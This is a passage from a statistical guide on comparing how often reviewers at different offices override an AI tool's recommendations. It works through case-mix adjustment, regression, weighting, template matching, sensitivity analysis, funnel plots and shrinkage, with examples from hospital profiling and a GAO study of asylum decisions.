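Kitagawa's method uses averages so that neither site serves as the baseline. The formula that Koulish and Calvo used for immigration officers takes its weights from one group at a time, so its result depends on which group comes first. For sites A and B, it gives either +17.4 and −4.2 points or +15.0 and −1.8 points.

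The −3.0 points for behaviour, like Koulish and Calvo's "punitive bias", also include the effects of any case differences not recorded in the log.

### Regression and its odds ratios

With many features, or features such as age that have no natural categories, auditors usually turn to *logistic regression*, the kind of model that Yoo and colleagues used to compare groups of doctors. For the two sites it can be as simple as

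log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × (1 if the case is at Site B, otherwise 0) + c × (1 if the case is complex, otherwise 0)

where p is the probability of an override and p ÷ (1 − p) is its odds. Software finds the values of a, b and c that fit the 2,000 cases best, which are −2.97, 0.22 and 2.12. The *site term*, b, measures how B differs from A on cases of the same kind. Raising the constant e to the power of b gives the odds ratio, 1.25. If the auditor leaves out complexity, the odds ratio is 0.40, so the adjustment reverses the ranking, just as standardization did.

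An odds ratio of 1.25 corresponds to different changes in the override rate for different kinds of case. In this model, moving a routine case from A to B raises the chance of an override from 4.9% to 6.0%, or 1.1 points, while moving a complex case raises it from 30.0% to 34.9%, or 4.9 points. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that B overrides 25% more often, or that its rate is 25 points higher. A manager who sees only the ratio can't tell whether the difference is trivial or noticeable.

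An auditor can turn the model into adjusted rates in three steps, which the guide *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials* calls *marginal standardisation*. The auditor fits the model, uses it to predict an override probability for every case as if the case had gone to a given site, and averages the predictions. *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios* writes the same calculation as a formula for people exposed or not exposed to a health risk. For sites it becomes

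adjusted rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over all n cases of the predicted probability at that site

Each site's average covers all 2,000 cases, including the 1,000 that site never handled. The averages are 17.5% for A and 20.5% for B. These are within 0.1 percentage points of the directly standardized rates because the 2,000 cases have an even mix.

Analysts often take a shortcut and make a single prediction for an average case instead of averaging predictions. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* calls this the *conditional* method. The average case here is half complex, although no real case is. For that average case, the model predicts 12.9% at A and 15.6% at B, well below the rates for the real cases. The gap between the sites barely changes in this example, but a reader who compared 12.9% with A's crude rate of 25% would overestimate how much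 of the rate case mix explains.

Regression can also use a feature without cutting it into bands. *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression* does this with age in a study of thyroid disease. The model predicts the risk for each sex at each year of age, and the analyst weights the predictions by the national population. For a man of 65, the predicted log odds are −4.18, a risk of about 1.5%. A benefits agency could treat the value of a claim the same way.

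If a site's reviewers approved every recommendation, ordinary logistic regression gives no finite estimate for that site's term. Firth's penalization fixes this, but *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* shows that it tends to pull every predicted probability towards 50%. In the simplest model, with no case features, it amounts to adding half an override and half an approval to the data. One override in 100 cases then becomes 1.5 in 101, so the estimated rate rises from 1% to almost 1.5%. Where reviewers rarely override, the adjusted override rates will be too high, especially at small sites.

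### When sites differ on only some kinds of case

The regression for A and B has one site term, so it estimates a single odds ratio between the sites for all kinds of case. This suits A and B, whose odds ratios are nearly the same for routine cases (1.21) and complex ones (1.26). It would fit A and D badly, because D's reviewers override routine recommendations twice as often as A's (10% against 5%) but complex ones less often (25% against 30%).

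The same regression gives an odds ratio of exactly 1 between A and D, because the two differences cancel. Direct standardization to an even mix also gives both sites 17.5%. An auditor who reported either result alone would tell head office that the sites do not differ, when D's reviewers may be changing routine recommendations for no good reason and approving complex ones that they should change.

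The remedy is to add an *interaction* to the regression, an extra term for complex cases at one of the sites, which lets the difference between sites vary with the kind of case. If the term matters, the auditor should first report each site's rate for each kind of case. A single adjusted rate can follow, along with the mix of cases it assumes. A's adjusted rate is higher than D's if more than half of the cases in that mix are complex, and lower if fewer than half are.

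Testing an interaction for every feature would produce false alarms, so choosing a few features in advance is better. The direction of the recommendation is an obvious candidate, because reviewers at one site may be more willing to reject lenient recommendations than reviewers at another are.

### Cases that one site never sees

Suppose now that head office sends all complex cases elsewhere, so that B reviews only routine ones. B's reviewers override 6% of these, and its log contains no complex cases, so direct standardization to an even mix is impossible. The regression still produces an adjusted rate of 20.1% for B. It does this by applying the odds ratio between A and B on routine cases, 1.21, to A's complex cases, which gives an estimated override rate of 34.2% for complex cases at B.

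That is extrapolation, and it can't be checked against B's log. The software prints 20.1% without a warning, but the site's adjusted rate would be 8% if B's reviewers overrode 10% of complex recommendations and 33% if they overrode 60%.

Making sites comparable also requires *overlap*, which means that each kind of case in the comparison occurs at every site. For hospitals, *Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights* (Keele, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2020) requires that any type of patient in the target population have some chance of receiving care at any of the hospitals. A hospital that treats only women doesn't meet this condition if the target population includes men.

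With two or three features, an auditor can check overlap by counting the cases of each kind at each site before running any model. If a site has no cases of one kind, the auditor should leave that kind out of the comparison. For A and the new B, the auditor would compare 5% with 6% on routine cases and state that the comparison covers only 200 of A's 1,000 cases. To learn about the other 800, head office would have to compare A with sites that also review complex cases.

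### Weighting the cases a site does have

When there are many features, almost every combination is rare, so counting stops working. The *propensity score* reduces the features to one number per case, the estimated probability that a case with those features goes to a particular site. A regression usually estimates this probability, but counts are enough for the original table. A handles 800 of the 1,000 complex cases and 200 of the 1,000 routine ones, so a complex case has a probability of 0.8 of going to A, and a routine case 0.2.

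The auditor then weights each case by one divided by the probability that a case like it would go to the site it went to, so cases that are unusual for their site count for more.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, routine | 200 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Site A, complex | 800 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Site B, routine | 800 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1,000 | 60 |
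| Site B, complex | 200 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 1,000 | 350 |

After weighting, both sites have the same case mix as the full set of 2,000 cases. A's adjusted rate is 350 ÷ 2,000, or 17.5%, and B's is 410 ÷ 2,000, or 20.5%.

Weighting has a cost in precision, because a few cases now carry much of the result. The *effective sample size* measures this cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

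The effective sample size for each site is 2,000² ÷ 6,250 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. If B had only 10 complex cases among its 1,000 and the auditor still weighted it to an even mix, those 10 would make up half of the result, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40, a sign of poor overlap.

Keele and colleagues note that weights from estimated propensity scores can be unstable and can leave the sites unbalanced. Their alternative, *balancing weights*, skips the propensity score and searches directly for weights that make each hospital's patients resemble all patients. They first list the features to balance and calculate each feature's average over everyone. A computer then chooses weights for each hospital that make the following sum as small as possible:

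(distance between the hospital's weighted averages and the overall averages)² + λ × n × sum of the squared weights

Here n is the hospital's number of patients. The weights at each hospital are nonnegative and add up to 1. The first term is small when the hospital's weighted mix is close to the target, and the second is small when no patient counts for much more than another. The analyst sets λ to decide how much closeness to give up for precision. The analyst fixes the weights before using patients' outcomes, so nobody can adjust the weights to make a hospital look better.

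Keele and colleagues applied the method to complications after general surgery in 621,667 patients at 523 hospitals in Pennsylvania, Florida and New York. With λ at zero, the weights removed 82% of the estimated bias from patient mix, and the average effective sample size was 194. Raising λ to 0.05 reduced that share to 79% but more than doubled the average effective sample size, to 438.

The weights greatly changed some hospitals' complication rates. One hospital had a rate of 6.7%, half the average of 13.5%, but its patients were fairly young and only 15% of them came in for urgent procedures. Its adjusted rate was 16%. Another hospital, where 60% of procedures were urgent and patients typically had about three other illnesses, went from 20.7% to 9.6%. Across all hospitals, the standard deviation of the rates fell from 5.1 percentage points to 2.7. Patient mix therefore explained about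 70% of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

These hospital figures concern surgery, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how much of the variation in override rates case mix explains. They also cover only the illnesses and circumstances recorded in insurance claims. The largest imbalances after weighting were at some of the smallest hospitals, where there were few patients to choose from. Keele and colleagues offer a regression correction for the remaining imbalance, but acknowledge that it is essentially extrapolation.

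### Matching every site to one template

*Template matching* comes closer to giving each site the same cases. Jeffrey Silber, Paul Rosenbaum and colleagues introduced it for hospital audits in 2014. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, they compared 217 hospitals on very similar patients and found substantial differences in their outcomes.

Keele and colleagues carried out the procedure on their own data for comparison. They drew 500 random samples of 300 patients from the whole population and used the sample whose averages were closest to the population's as the template. For each hospital, they used a computer to match each template patient to a similar patient there, and dropped template patients without an acceptable match. The hospital's adjusted complication rate was the rate among its matched patients.

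In the two-site example, a template of 300 cases would have 150 routine and 150 complex ones. Both sites have enough of each. At their usual rates, A's reviewers would override 17.5% of their matched cases and B's 20.5%. The comparison would leave out the other 700 cases at each site.

Template matching's main weakness is that it discards cases. In Keele and colleagues' data, it removed less than half of the estimated bias and used fewer than 300 patients per hospital on average. The test was somewhat unfair to template matching because it included hospitals with poor matches, which Silber and colleagues had left out of their study, but weighting was tested on the same hospitals.

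In return, template matching produces comparisons that people can inspect. Head office could put a Leeds application next to its Bristol match and ask an experienced manager whether the two are really alike. She couldn't judge that from a weight of 1.25 alone.

An auditor who uses a template must also decide which cases to compare. *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance* adapts the method to hospitals for US military veterans. Its researchers excluded rare diagnoses and any hospital with fewer than 900 eligible stays in 2017. They tried a single template for all hospitals and also five separate templates for hospitals grouped by critical care capacity. With separate templates, a small hospital's matches are likely to be closer, but an auditor can no longer compare its result with a large hospital's.

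The other methods involve the same decision, though it is easier to overlook.

| Method | Cases the result describes | If a site has no complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct standardization | The standard mix | The site has no adjusted rate |
| Indirect standardization | Each site's own cases | The ratio covers routine cases only |
| Regression with averaged predictions | All cases in the average | The model fills in a rate for complex cases |
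| Propensity or balancing weights | The target mix, often all cases at all sites | No weights can reach the target |
| Template matching | Cases like those in the template | The template's complex cases have no match |

### Asylum decisions in different courts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used regression to compare asylum decisions across immigration courts in *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016). The judges decided applications without AI recommendations, so the outcome is the share they granted, not an override rate. The problem of comparing sites with different cases is the same.

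The study covers 595,795 applications that immigration courts completed between October 1994 and September 2014. GAO separated *affirmative* applications from *defensive* ones. People file affirmative applications on their own initiative, and these reach a judge if an asylum officer does not grant them. People make defensive applications in court to avoid deportation. From May 2007 on, judges granted 66% of affirmative applications in New York and less than 5% in Atlanta and Omaha.

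The applicants differed too. Judges granted more than half of the affirmative applications from Chinese and Ethiopian nationals and less than 5% of those from Mexicans and Hondurans. GAO therefore fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the applicant's nationality and language, whether they had a lawyer or dependents, and whether they had applied within a year of arrival. For defensive applications, it also controlled for detention. The regression included the judge's sex, experience and caseload, the president in office when the judge was appointed, and the federal circuit, which is the group of states that shares an appeals court.

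GAO estimated that an affirmative applicant with typical characteristics had an average chance of 32%, or −0.75 in log odds. The courts varied around this average with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log-odds scale. The middle 95% of courts in the model fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which is a range of −1.44 to −0.07 in log odds, or chances of 19% to 48%. GAO made the same calculation for defensive applications and for individual judges.

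| Estimated chance of asylum for a typical applicant | Across courts | Across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative application | 19% to 48% | 13% to 60% |
| Defensive application | 18% to 56% | 11% to 68% |

Considerable variation therefore remains after adjustment. Subtracting the 29-point range for affirmative applications from the crude gap between New York and Atlanta would not show how much of the gap is due to case mix, because the gap is between two actual courts and the range describes a distribution in the model. The range is also uncertain, since GAO's confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.16 to 0.58. The true range could be as narrow as 26% to 39% or as wide as 13% to 59%.

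In its summary, GAO misreads an odds ratio in the way the two-site example warns about. It reports that the grant rate for affirmative applicants with a lawyer is 3.1 times the rate for those without one, but the regression table shows that 3.1 is an odds ratio. The typical applicant has a lawyer and a 32% chance of a grant. Without the lawyer, the chance would be about 13%, so the ratio of the rates is about 2.4.

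An earlier GAO study (2008) found that affirmative applicants' likelihood of being granted asylum was 12 times higher in San Francisco than in Atlanta, even after adjustment. This figure is probably also an odds ratio, because Atlanta's judges granted 6% of affirmative applications at the time, and 12 times that would be 72%, more than any court in the study granted.

The choice of controls narrows GAO's range for courts. In the 2016 model, the odds of asylum in the circuit that includes Atlanta and Miami were 0.17 times those in New York's circuit. That would lower a typical applicant's chance from 32% to about 7%, far below the bottom of GAO's range. The model holds the circuit constant, so the range excludes this difference. Excluding it is reasonable for evaluating judges, who have to follow their own appeals court, but not if Congress wants to know how much an applicant's location matters.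 Holding judges' experience and caseload constant can hide differences between courts in the same way.

GAO also assumed that each feature has the same effect in every court, so that having a lawyer changes the odds by the same factor in Omaha as in New York. But courts can receive very different applicants. GAO gives the example of Mandarin-speaking Chinese nationals, who may be concentrated in New York. If a court rarely receives such applicants, the estimate for that court depends more on GAO's assumption than on the court's own decisions. GAO acknowledges that its typical applicant may also be unrealistic, because the most common language in the data may not be spoken in the most common country.

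The most serious gap is in the merits of the applications, because the courts' case management system doesn't record what persecution an applicant described or whether the judge believed it. If asylum officers in one region grant most of the strong affirmative applications themselves, the local court receives weaker ones, and its judges will look harsh even after adjustment for nationality and language.

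Differences between judges in the same court are harder to attribute to case mix, because the courts generally assign cases to judges at random, apart from special dockets such as those for children. In New York, the crude grant rates of 33 judges for affirmative applications ranged from 23% to 83%. Random assignment tends to balance the merits of cases across judges as well as their recorded features, so case mix is unlikely to explain most of such a wide range.

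## How sure can an audit be that an adjusted difference is real?

Immigration courts can balance cases between judges in the same building by assigning cases at random, but organisations rarely do this across offices in different cities. Even after adjustment, a gap between two offices can come from a feature of the cases that nobody recorded. It can also come from chance, because each office has a limited number of cases and reviewers. Before concluding that the reviewers differ, an auditor can estimate how large a gap each of these could produce.

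### How much can an unrecorded kind of case explain?

Suppose the benefits agency's offices in Exeter and Truro use a tool that can't read handwritten medical letters. Reviewers at both offices override 50% of recommendations on claims with such a letter and 5% of the rest. Claims with these letters make up 10% of Exeter's cases and 2% of Truro's, but the log doesn't mark them. Exeter's override rate will be 9.5% and Truro's 5.9%, a ratio of 1.61. Adjusting for features unrelated to the letters won't remove this difference.

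For reviewers who treat like cases alike, the general formula is

ratio of override rates = (1 + (g − 1) × p1) ÷ (1 + (g − 1) × p0)

where g is how many times likelier an override is for the hidden kind of case, and p1 and p0 are its shares at the two sites. With g = 10 and shares of 10% and 2%, this is 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.61. Other values of g, with the same shares, give other ratios.

| Times likelier an override is (g) | Ratio between identical reviewers |
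|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.61 |
| 25 | 2.30 |

A g of 10 is high but realistic when a rule covers the hidden cases. In the US probation data, g is about 11 for sex offences. Ordinary case features tend to be weaker. In the Seoul emergency department that Yoo and colleagues studied, doctors overrode alerts for patients with lacerations 1.8 times as often as for patients with nausea or vomiting. A hidden feature of that strength, present in 10% of cases at one site and 2% at the other, would produce a ratio of only 1.06. An auditor should ask every site about local rules and special categories before considering subtler differences.

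An audit can also use the formula to work out how large an effect the letters would need to have to explain a gap. If Exeter's adjusted rate is 1.5 times Truro's, the letters can explain the whole gap only if reviewers override those claims about eight times as often as others.

An auditor can usually go back and measure a feature she missed, which medical researchers often can't do. She could open 200 randomly chosen files at each office, count the letters and put the shares into the formula. This only works for features that leave a trace in the file, and a claimant's manner on the telephone may influence a reviewer without leaving one.

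### The E-value and its critics

If nobody knows what the hidden feature might be, the auditor has no shares to enter. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a limit that requires only two numbers. One is g, and the other is a, which is how many times as common the feature is at one site as at the other:

largest possible ratio = (a × g) ÷ (a + g − 1)

The limit holds for any kind of hidden feature, including a combination of several. If a and g are equal, the smallest value that could produce an observed ratio R is

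E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 2.37. A hidden feature that is 2.37 times as common at one site, and makes an override 2.37 times as likely, could produce the whole gap. If one number is lower, the other must be higher. For example, a feature that is only twice as common would have to triple the chance of an override. Neither number can be below 1.5, a condition that goes back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

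*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) quotes the usual interpretation that a large E-value means only considerable confounding could explain the result. But the formula describes a worst case. A feature with both strengths at 2.37 reaches a ratio of 1.5 only if every case at one site has it and 42% of cases at the other do. If the shares were 4.7% and 2%, the ratio would be 1.04. For Exeter and Truro, where a is 5 and g is 10, the limit is 3.57, but the actual ratio is 1.61. When the likely hidden features are rare, the E-value can therefore make a result look more fragile than it is.

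An E-value also can't show that a hidden feature does explain a gap. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (Porotsky, 2026) illustrates confounding with fertility treatment data in which women aged 45 to 50 had 1.42 times the success rate of women aged 43 and 44. The older group used donor eggs more often. Separating treatments with donor eggs from those with the patient's own eggs reversed the result, to a ratio of 0.76. If nobody had recorded the source of the eggs, a researcher could still have calculated an E-value of 2.19 for the original ratio but would not have known about the reversal.

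Porotsky proposes listing every combination of probabilities that fits the known rates and associations, then calculating what share of them remove the effect. The method requires an estimate of how common the hidden feature is. The share can be read as the probability that the effect is false only if there is some reason to think all the combinations are equally likely.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, respond to a survey of 87 articles that used E-values. They accept that researchers can misuse the E-value. They give no cut-off for a large one, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on what the analyst has already adjusted for. They concede that even a large E-value is weak evidence when several important features are missing. Another problem is that researchers may report the E-value only when it supports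 their conclusion.

Of the 87 articles, 38% gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. Suppose two sites with 1,000 cases each have override rates of 15% and 10%, a ratio of 1.5 with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.90. The E-value is 2.37 for the ratio but only 1.65 for the lower end of the interval, so a hidden feature with a fairly modest effect could shrink the gap to one that chance could explain.

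VanderWeele and Mathur recommend comparing the E-value with the strength of recorded features. In Seoul, residents overrode alerts 1.15 times as often as faculty, which gives an E-value of 1.56. A hidden feature as strongly related to overrides as the patient's main complaint could account for that gap if its frequency differed enough between the two groups' patients, so the difference between residents and faculty is less certain than it looked.

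### How far can chance move an override rate?

Suppose a site's reviewers override 10% of recommendations in the long run. The rate in a particular month will usually, meaning 95% of the time, fall within

10% ± 1.96 × √(10% × 90% ÷ number of cases)

If a site's true override rate is 10%, its observed rate will fall between 4% and 16% about 95% of the time with 100 cases, and between 8.7% and 11.3% with 2,000 cases. Two small offices with observed override rates of 5% and 15% may therefore have reviewers with the same underlying rate.

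Low override rates need particular care, because a site can have no overrides by chance and look as if it is rubber-stamping. In *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, Normand and Shahian (2007) report that 2.19% of heart surgery patients in Massachusetts died within 30 days. One hospital had no deaths in 26 operations, but a hospital with the average death rate would have a 56% chance of the same result. Likewise, a Claude Code user who rejects 3% of permission prompts, the share that Anthropic reports, has a 5% chance of approving 98 in a row.

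Adjustment can lose enough precision to change the conclusion. For Sites A and B, the 95% interval for the crude gap of 13.2 percentage points runs from about 10 to 17, so chance is not a plausible explanation. After standardization to an even mix, B's rate is 3 points higher than A's, but the interval runs from −1 to +7, which includes zero.

The auditor can therefore say that case mix accounts for A's higher crude rate, but cannot say that B's reviewers override more readily than A's. If the rates stayed the same, each site would need more than 1,800 cases for the interval to exclude zero.

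### Twenty reviewers are not 2,000 independent cases

These calculations treat each case as a separate piece of evidence about the site. But one reviewer decides many cases, and a sceptical reviewer will override more of them than a trusting colleague would. Statisticians call this *clustering*. Its strength is the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer, and the usual correction is

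effective number of cases = cases ÷ (1 + (cases per reviewer − 1) × correlation)

Suppose 20 reviewers at a site handle 100 cases each, with a correlation of 0.05. The 2,000 cases then provide as much information as about 336 independent cases (2,000 ÷ 5.95). The range for a long-run rate of 10% widens from 8.7%–11.3% to 6.8%–13.2%.

At an average rate of 10%, even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that individual reviewers' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Collecting more cases from the same people barely helps. If each of the 20 reviewers handled 1,000 cases instead of 100, the effective number of cases would rise only from 336 to 393. With 200 reviewers handling 100 cases each, it would be about 3,360.

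The correction matters most when the audit is about the office, including its training and rules, because different staff might have produced a different rate. If head office only wants to know how these 20 people decided last month's cases, the differences between them are part of the answer, and it should look at each reviewer's rate. An office average of 10% could include one person who approves everything.

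### Funnel plots

An audit of many sites will find some unusual approval rates even if all the reviewers are alike. Of 40 identical sites, about two will fall outside their 95% limits by chance, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. An auditor who investigates every site outside its limits will therefore usually investigate at least one that is there only by chance.

A *funnel plot* shows all the sites at once, with the number of cases along the bottom and the override rate up the side. A horizontal line marks the average. Curved lines above and below it mark the range where a site would usually fall if it differed from the average only by chance. The curves are far apart for small sites and close together for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape. David Spiegelhalter, a British statistician, set out the method for comparing institutions in a 2005 paper.

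For adjusted results, the auditor can plot each site's ratio of observed to expected overrides. CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to a statistical software package, describes this version. The 95% limits are roughly

1 ± 1.96 ÷ √(expected overrides)

Site B, with 108.4 expected overrides, has limits of about 0.81 and 1.19, so its ratio of 1.09 is unremarkable.

Many funnel plots also have outer limits at 99.8%. With 40 identical sites, these would cause a false alarm in only about one audit in 13, but they miss more real problems. At an average override rate of 10%, the outer limits for a site with 100 cases are 0.7% and 19.3%. An office of that size whose true rate is half the average would fall below the lower limit only if it approved all 100 recommendations, which would happen less than 1% of the time. For an office with 2,000 cases, the lower limit is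 7.9%, and an office at half the average would almost certainly fall below it. An auditor who finds no small sites outside the outer limits has therefore learned little about those sites.

### When too many sites fall outside the funnel

Many more sites may fall outside the limits than chance would produce. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research (REF) on Spiegelhalter's work, attributes this partly to the inevitable limitations of risk adjustment. Small unrecorded differences between sites don't average out as cases accumulate, so even a trivial difference looks significant in a very large site.

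One remedy is to estimate the excess variation between sites and add it to the variation from chance. The limits then stop narrowing and become almost parallel. The following limits are for an average override rate of 10% and excess variation with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Cases at the site | 95% limits from chance alone | 95% limits with excess variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 2.9% to 17.1% |
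| 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 5.3% to 14.7% |
| 2,000 | 8.7% to 11.3% | 5.9% to 14.1% |
| 20,000 | 9.6% to 10.4% | 6.1% to 13.9% |

A site with 2,000 cases and an override rate of 13% is an outlier under one set of limits but not under the other. An article on Stafford Hospital in the statistics magazine Significance reports a similar effect in the official death index of English hospital trusts, where two ways of setting limits produce significantly different numbers of outliers.

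Wider limits are reasonable if the excess variation comes from unrecorded case features. But it may also come from differences between reviewers, and the plot can't distinguish the two. If half the offices review carefully and half approve almost everything, the excess variation will be large and the limits will widen until no office stands out. An audit of whether sites differ should therefore report the size of the excess variation as a finding.

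Normand and Shahian suggest that analysts could instead decide beforehand how much variation is acceptable. In their example, the odds at a high site are about 1.5 times the odds at a low one. With an average override rate of 10%, that spread would cover rates from about 8.4% to 11.9%. Head office would have to defend the spread it chose, but the worst offices' results couldn't widen it.

### Multilevel models pull small sites towards the average

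An ordinary regression estimates each site's term from that site's cases alone. A *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical model, treats the sites as members of a group:

log odds of an override = site term + effects of the case features

site terms follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ²

The model estimates μ and τ² from all the sites together, so the estimate for a site with few cases depends heavily on the group. Normand, Glickman and Gatsonis were among those who argued for this approach to comparing hospitals, in *Statistical methods for profiling providers of medical care* (1997). They and other critics objected that the US government's early hospital reports ignored the large differences in case numbers and the dependence between outcomes in the same hospital.

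Pulling an estimate towards the average is called *shrinkage*. On the scale of override rates, it works approximately like this:

estimate = w × site's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between sites ÷ (variance between sites + variance from chance)

Suppose the average is 10%, true rates vary between sites with a standard deviation of two points, and two sites each report 18%.

| | Small site | Large site |
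|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 2,000 |
| Observed override rate | 18% | 18% |
| Weight on the site's own rate (w) | 31% | 90% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 12.5% | 17.2% |

The small site's 18% is probably partly luck, so 12.5% is a better guess for next year if its reviewers resemble the others. These models also give the probability that a provider's true rate is above a chosen limit, as Christiansen and Morris (1997) point out in *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling*. In this example, the chance that the true rate exceeds 14% is about 18% for the small site and over 99% for the large one. Head office can act on those probabilities more easily than on a statement that one site is "significant" and the other isn't.

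### Does shrinkage protect small sites or hide them?

Medicare's Hospital Compare website used a multilevel model to report how many patients died within 30 days of a heart attack. Small hospitals had little data, so the model placed nearly all of them close to the national average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, call this a mistake. The small hospitals' combined data was enough to disprove the estimates, even though no single hospital had enough patients to disprove its own.

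To test the model, George and colleagues took 1,302 patients from the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack cases. They matched each one to five similar patients from the fifth of hospitals with the most cases. Then they compared actual deaths with the predictions of models they had fitted to earlier data.

| | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
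| Prediction with one average for all hospitals | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Prediction with an average that depends on hospital size | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The original kind of model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. When George and colleagues let the average vary with size, the predictions came close to the actual figures. They acknowledge that unrecorded differences between patients could still explain part of the gap in deaths. But the original model's failed prediction is a problem whatever the cause, because it was wrong about the deaths that actually occurred.

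In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a report for Medicare's administrators, the statisticians Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) defend shrinkage in principle. They argue that large reductions in reported variation are appropriate when true differences between hospitals are small. They also make it a top priority to consider shrinking each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals with similar attributes.

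However, Ash and colleagues urge caution about using the number of cases as one of those attributes, partly because a low number may be a sign of inadequate risk adjustment. They also insist that a hospital's attributes should not lower the standard for judging it. In an audit of overrides, an office's size could help estimate its true rate, but the expected number of overrides should depend only on its cases. Otherwise, if small offices usually approve everything, the auditor would expect that of them.

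Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, used simulations to measure how shrinkage affects the detection of bad hospitals. Each hospital had 200 heart bypass patients, and the bad ones had twice the average rate of death or major complications. Multilevel models, which use shrinkage, missed 90.6% of the bad hospitals, while models without shrinkage missed 65.3%. But 38.9% of the hospitals flagged by the models without shrinkage were average, compared with 5.3% of those flagged by the multilevel models.

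At those rates, for every 100 bad hospitals, a multilevel model would identify about nine and wrongly flag fewer than one average hospital. A model without shrinkage would identify about 35 and wrongly flag about 22. Glance and colleagues prefer the multilevel model if a false accusation does more harm than a missed problem. It does when head office uses the results to discipline staff. If a flag only leads someone to read 50 more files, missing nine out of ten bad sites is the worse mistake.

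A multilevel model can also fail to flag a large site that differs from the rest. Normand and Shahian describe a Massachusetts hospital with 419 heart operations and a death rate of 3.58%, against a state average of 2.19%. The model lowered the hospital's estimated rate to 2.58%, with an interval that included the average, partly because the hospital's own results had raised the estimated variation between hospitals. When Normand and Shahian left the hospital out and predicted its deaths from the other 12, they found only a 1% chance of a death rate as high as 3.58%. An auditor can repeat this check for each site.

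### Why league tables mislead

Chance alone will rank some sites above others even when all have the same underlying override rate. If 40 sites each review 100 cases a month and override 10% in the long run, the highest rate in a typical month is about 17% and the lowest about 4%, a ratio of about four. Early research on regional differences in health care used this ratio of highest to lowest. Normand and Shahian note that it cannot be calculated when the lowest rate is zero, and that such measures depend on the number and size of the institutions.

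Small sites also tend to appear at both ends of the table. If 20 of the 40 identical sites had 2,000 cases each, the highest rate among those large sites would typically be about 11%, and about three in ten of the small sites would exceed it by chance. The most and least sceptical reviewers would both seem to work in small offices, and head office might look for an explanation in how those offices are run.

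Rules such as "inspect the bottom 5%" have the same flaw, because they select the same number of sites however small the differences are. Spiegelhalter's letter to a medical journal, *Funnel plots for institutional comparison*, discusses control charts, a related type of graph that researchers had proposed for presenting results without spurious ranking. He disagrees with their choice of scale and their approximate limits, and objects that the graph obscures the actual rates. A funnel plot shows those rates without ranking the sites.

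Publishing a ranking can also change the data behind it. Surgeons whose results are public have an incentive to record more illnesses before an operation, because this raises the number of deaths the model predicts. Normand and Shahian also cite a survey in which 63% of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients after such reports appeared. An office could similarly lower its adjusted override rate by marking more claims as complex or sending difficult ones elsewhere, without changing how its reviewers treat recommendations.

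## Can an audit give every site the same cases?

Adjusting for case mix relies on each office's own records, which the office can change, and requires guessing at features that nobody recorded. An auditor who controls which cases each office receives avoids both problems.

### Sending cases to offices at random

At the benefits agency, reviewers in York and Hull catch 80% of the tool's errors, and those in Derby catch 23.75%. York and Derby still report the same override rate because York's claims are easier. Suppose the agency puts all 6,000 monthly claims from the three offices into a *common queue*, and a computer sends each claim to an office at random. The tool is wrong on 15% of the pooled claims, so it will be wrong on about 15% of the claims each office receives.

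| Office | Override rate on its own claims | Override rate on shared claims |
|---|---|---|
| York | 8.75% | 16.25% |
| Hull | 20% | 16.25% |
| Derby | 8.75% | 7.8% |

York and Hull now have the same rate, and only Derby's differs. Random assignment also balances case features missing from the log, so only chance and the offices themselves can produce a gap. The agency would need to pool only some of its claims. About 230 shared claims per office would be enough to detect the difference between York and Derby four times out of five, if the reviewers within an office decide alike.

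The comparison measures how sending a claim to Derby rather than York affects what happens to it. It does not separate the effect of the reviewers from that of their workload or local rules, and it does not show which overrides were right. To determine that, experts would have to decide a sample of the claims independently. The result also covers only claims that any office can handle. Claims that need a home visit have to stay local, so the common queue provides no evidence about how offices review them.

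Pooling also means that York's reviewers meet an error in 15% of claims instead of 5%, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The pooled results may therefore overstate how well York performs on its own claims. Offices can also undo the randomization by returning claims they find difficult, so the auditor should count every claim under the office that first received it, even if another office decides it.

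### What random assignment within one office leaves out

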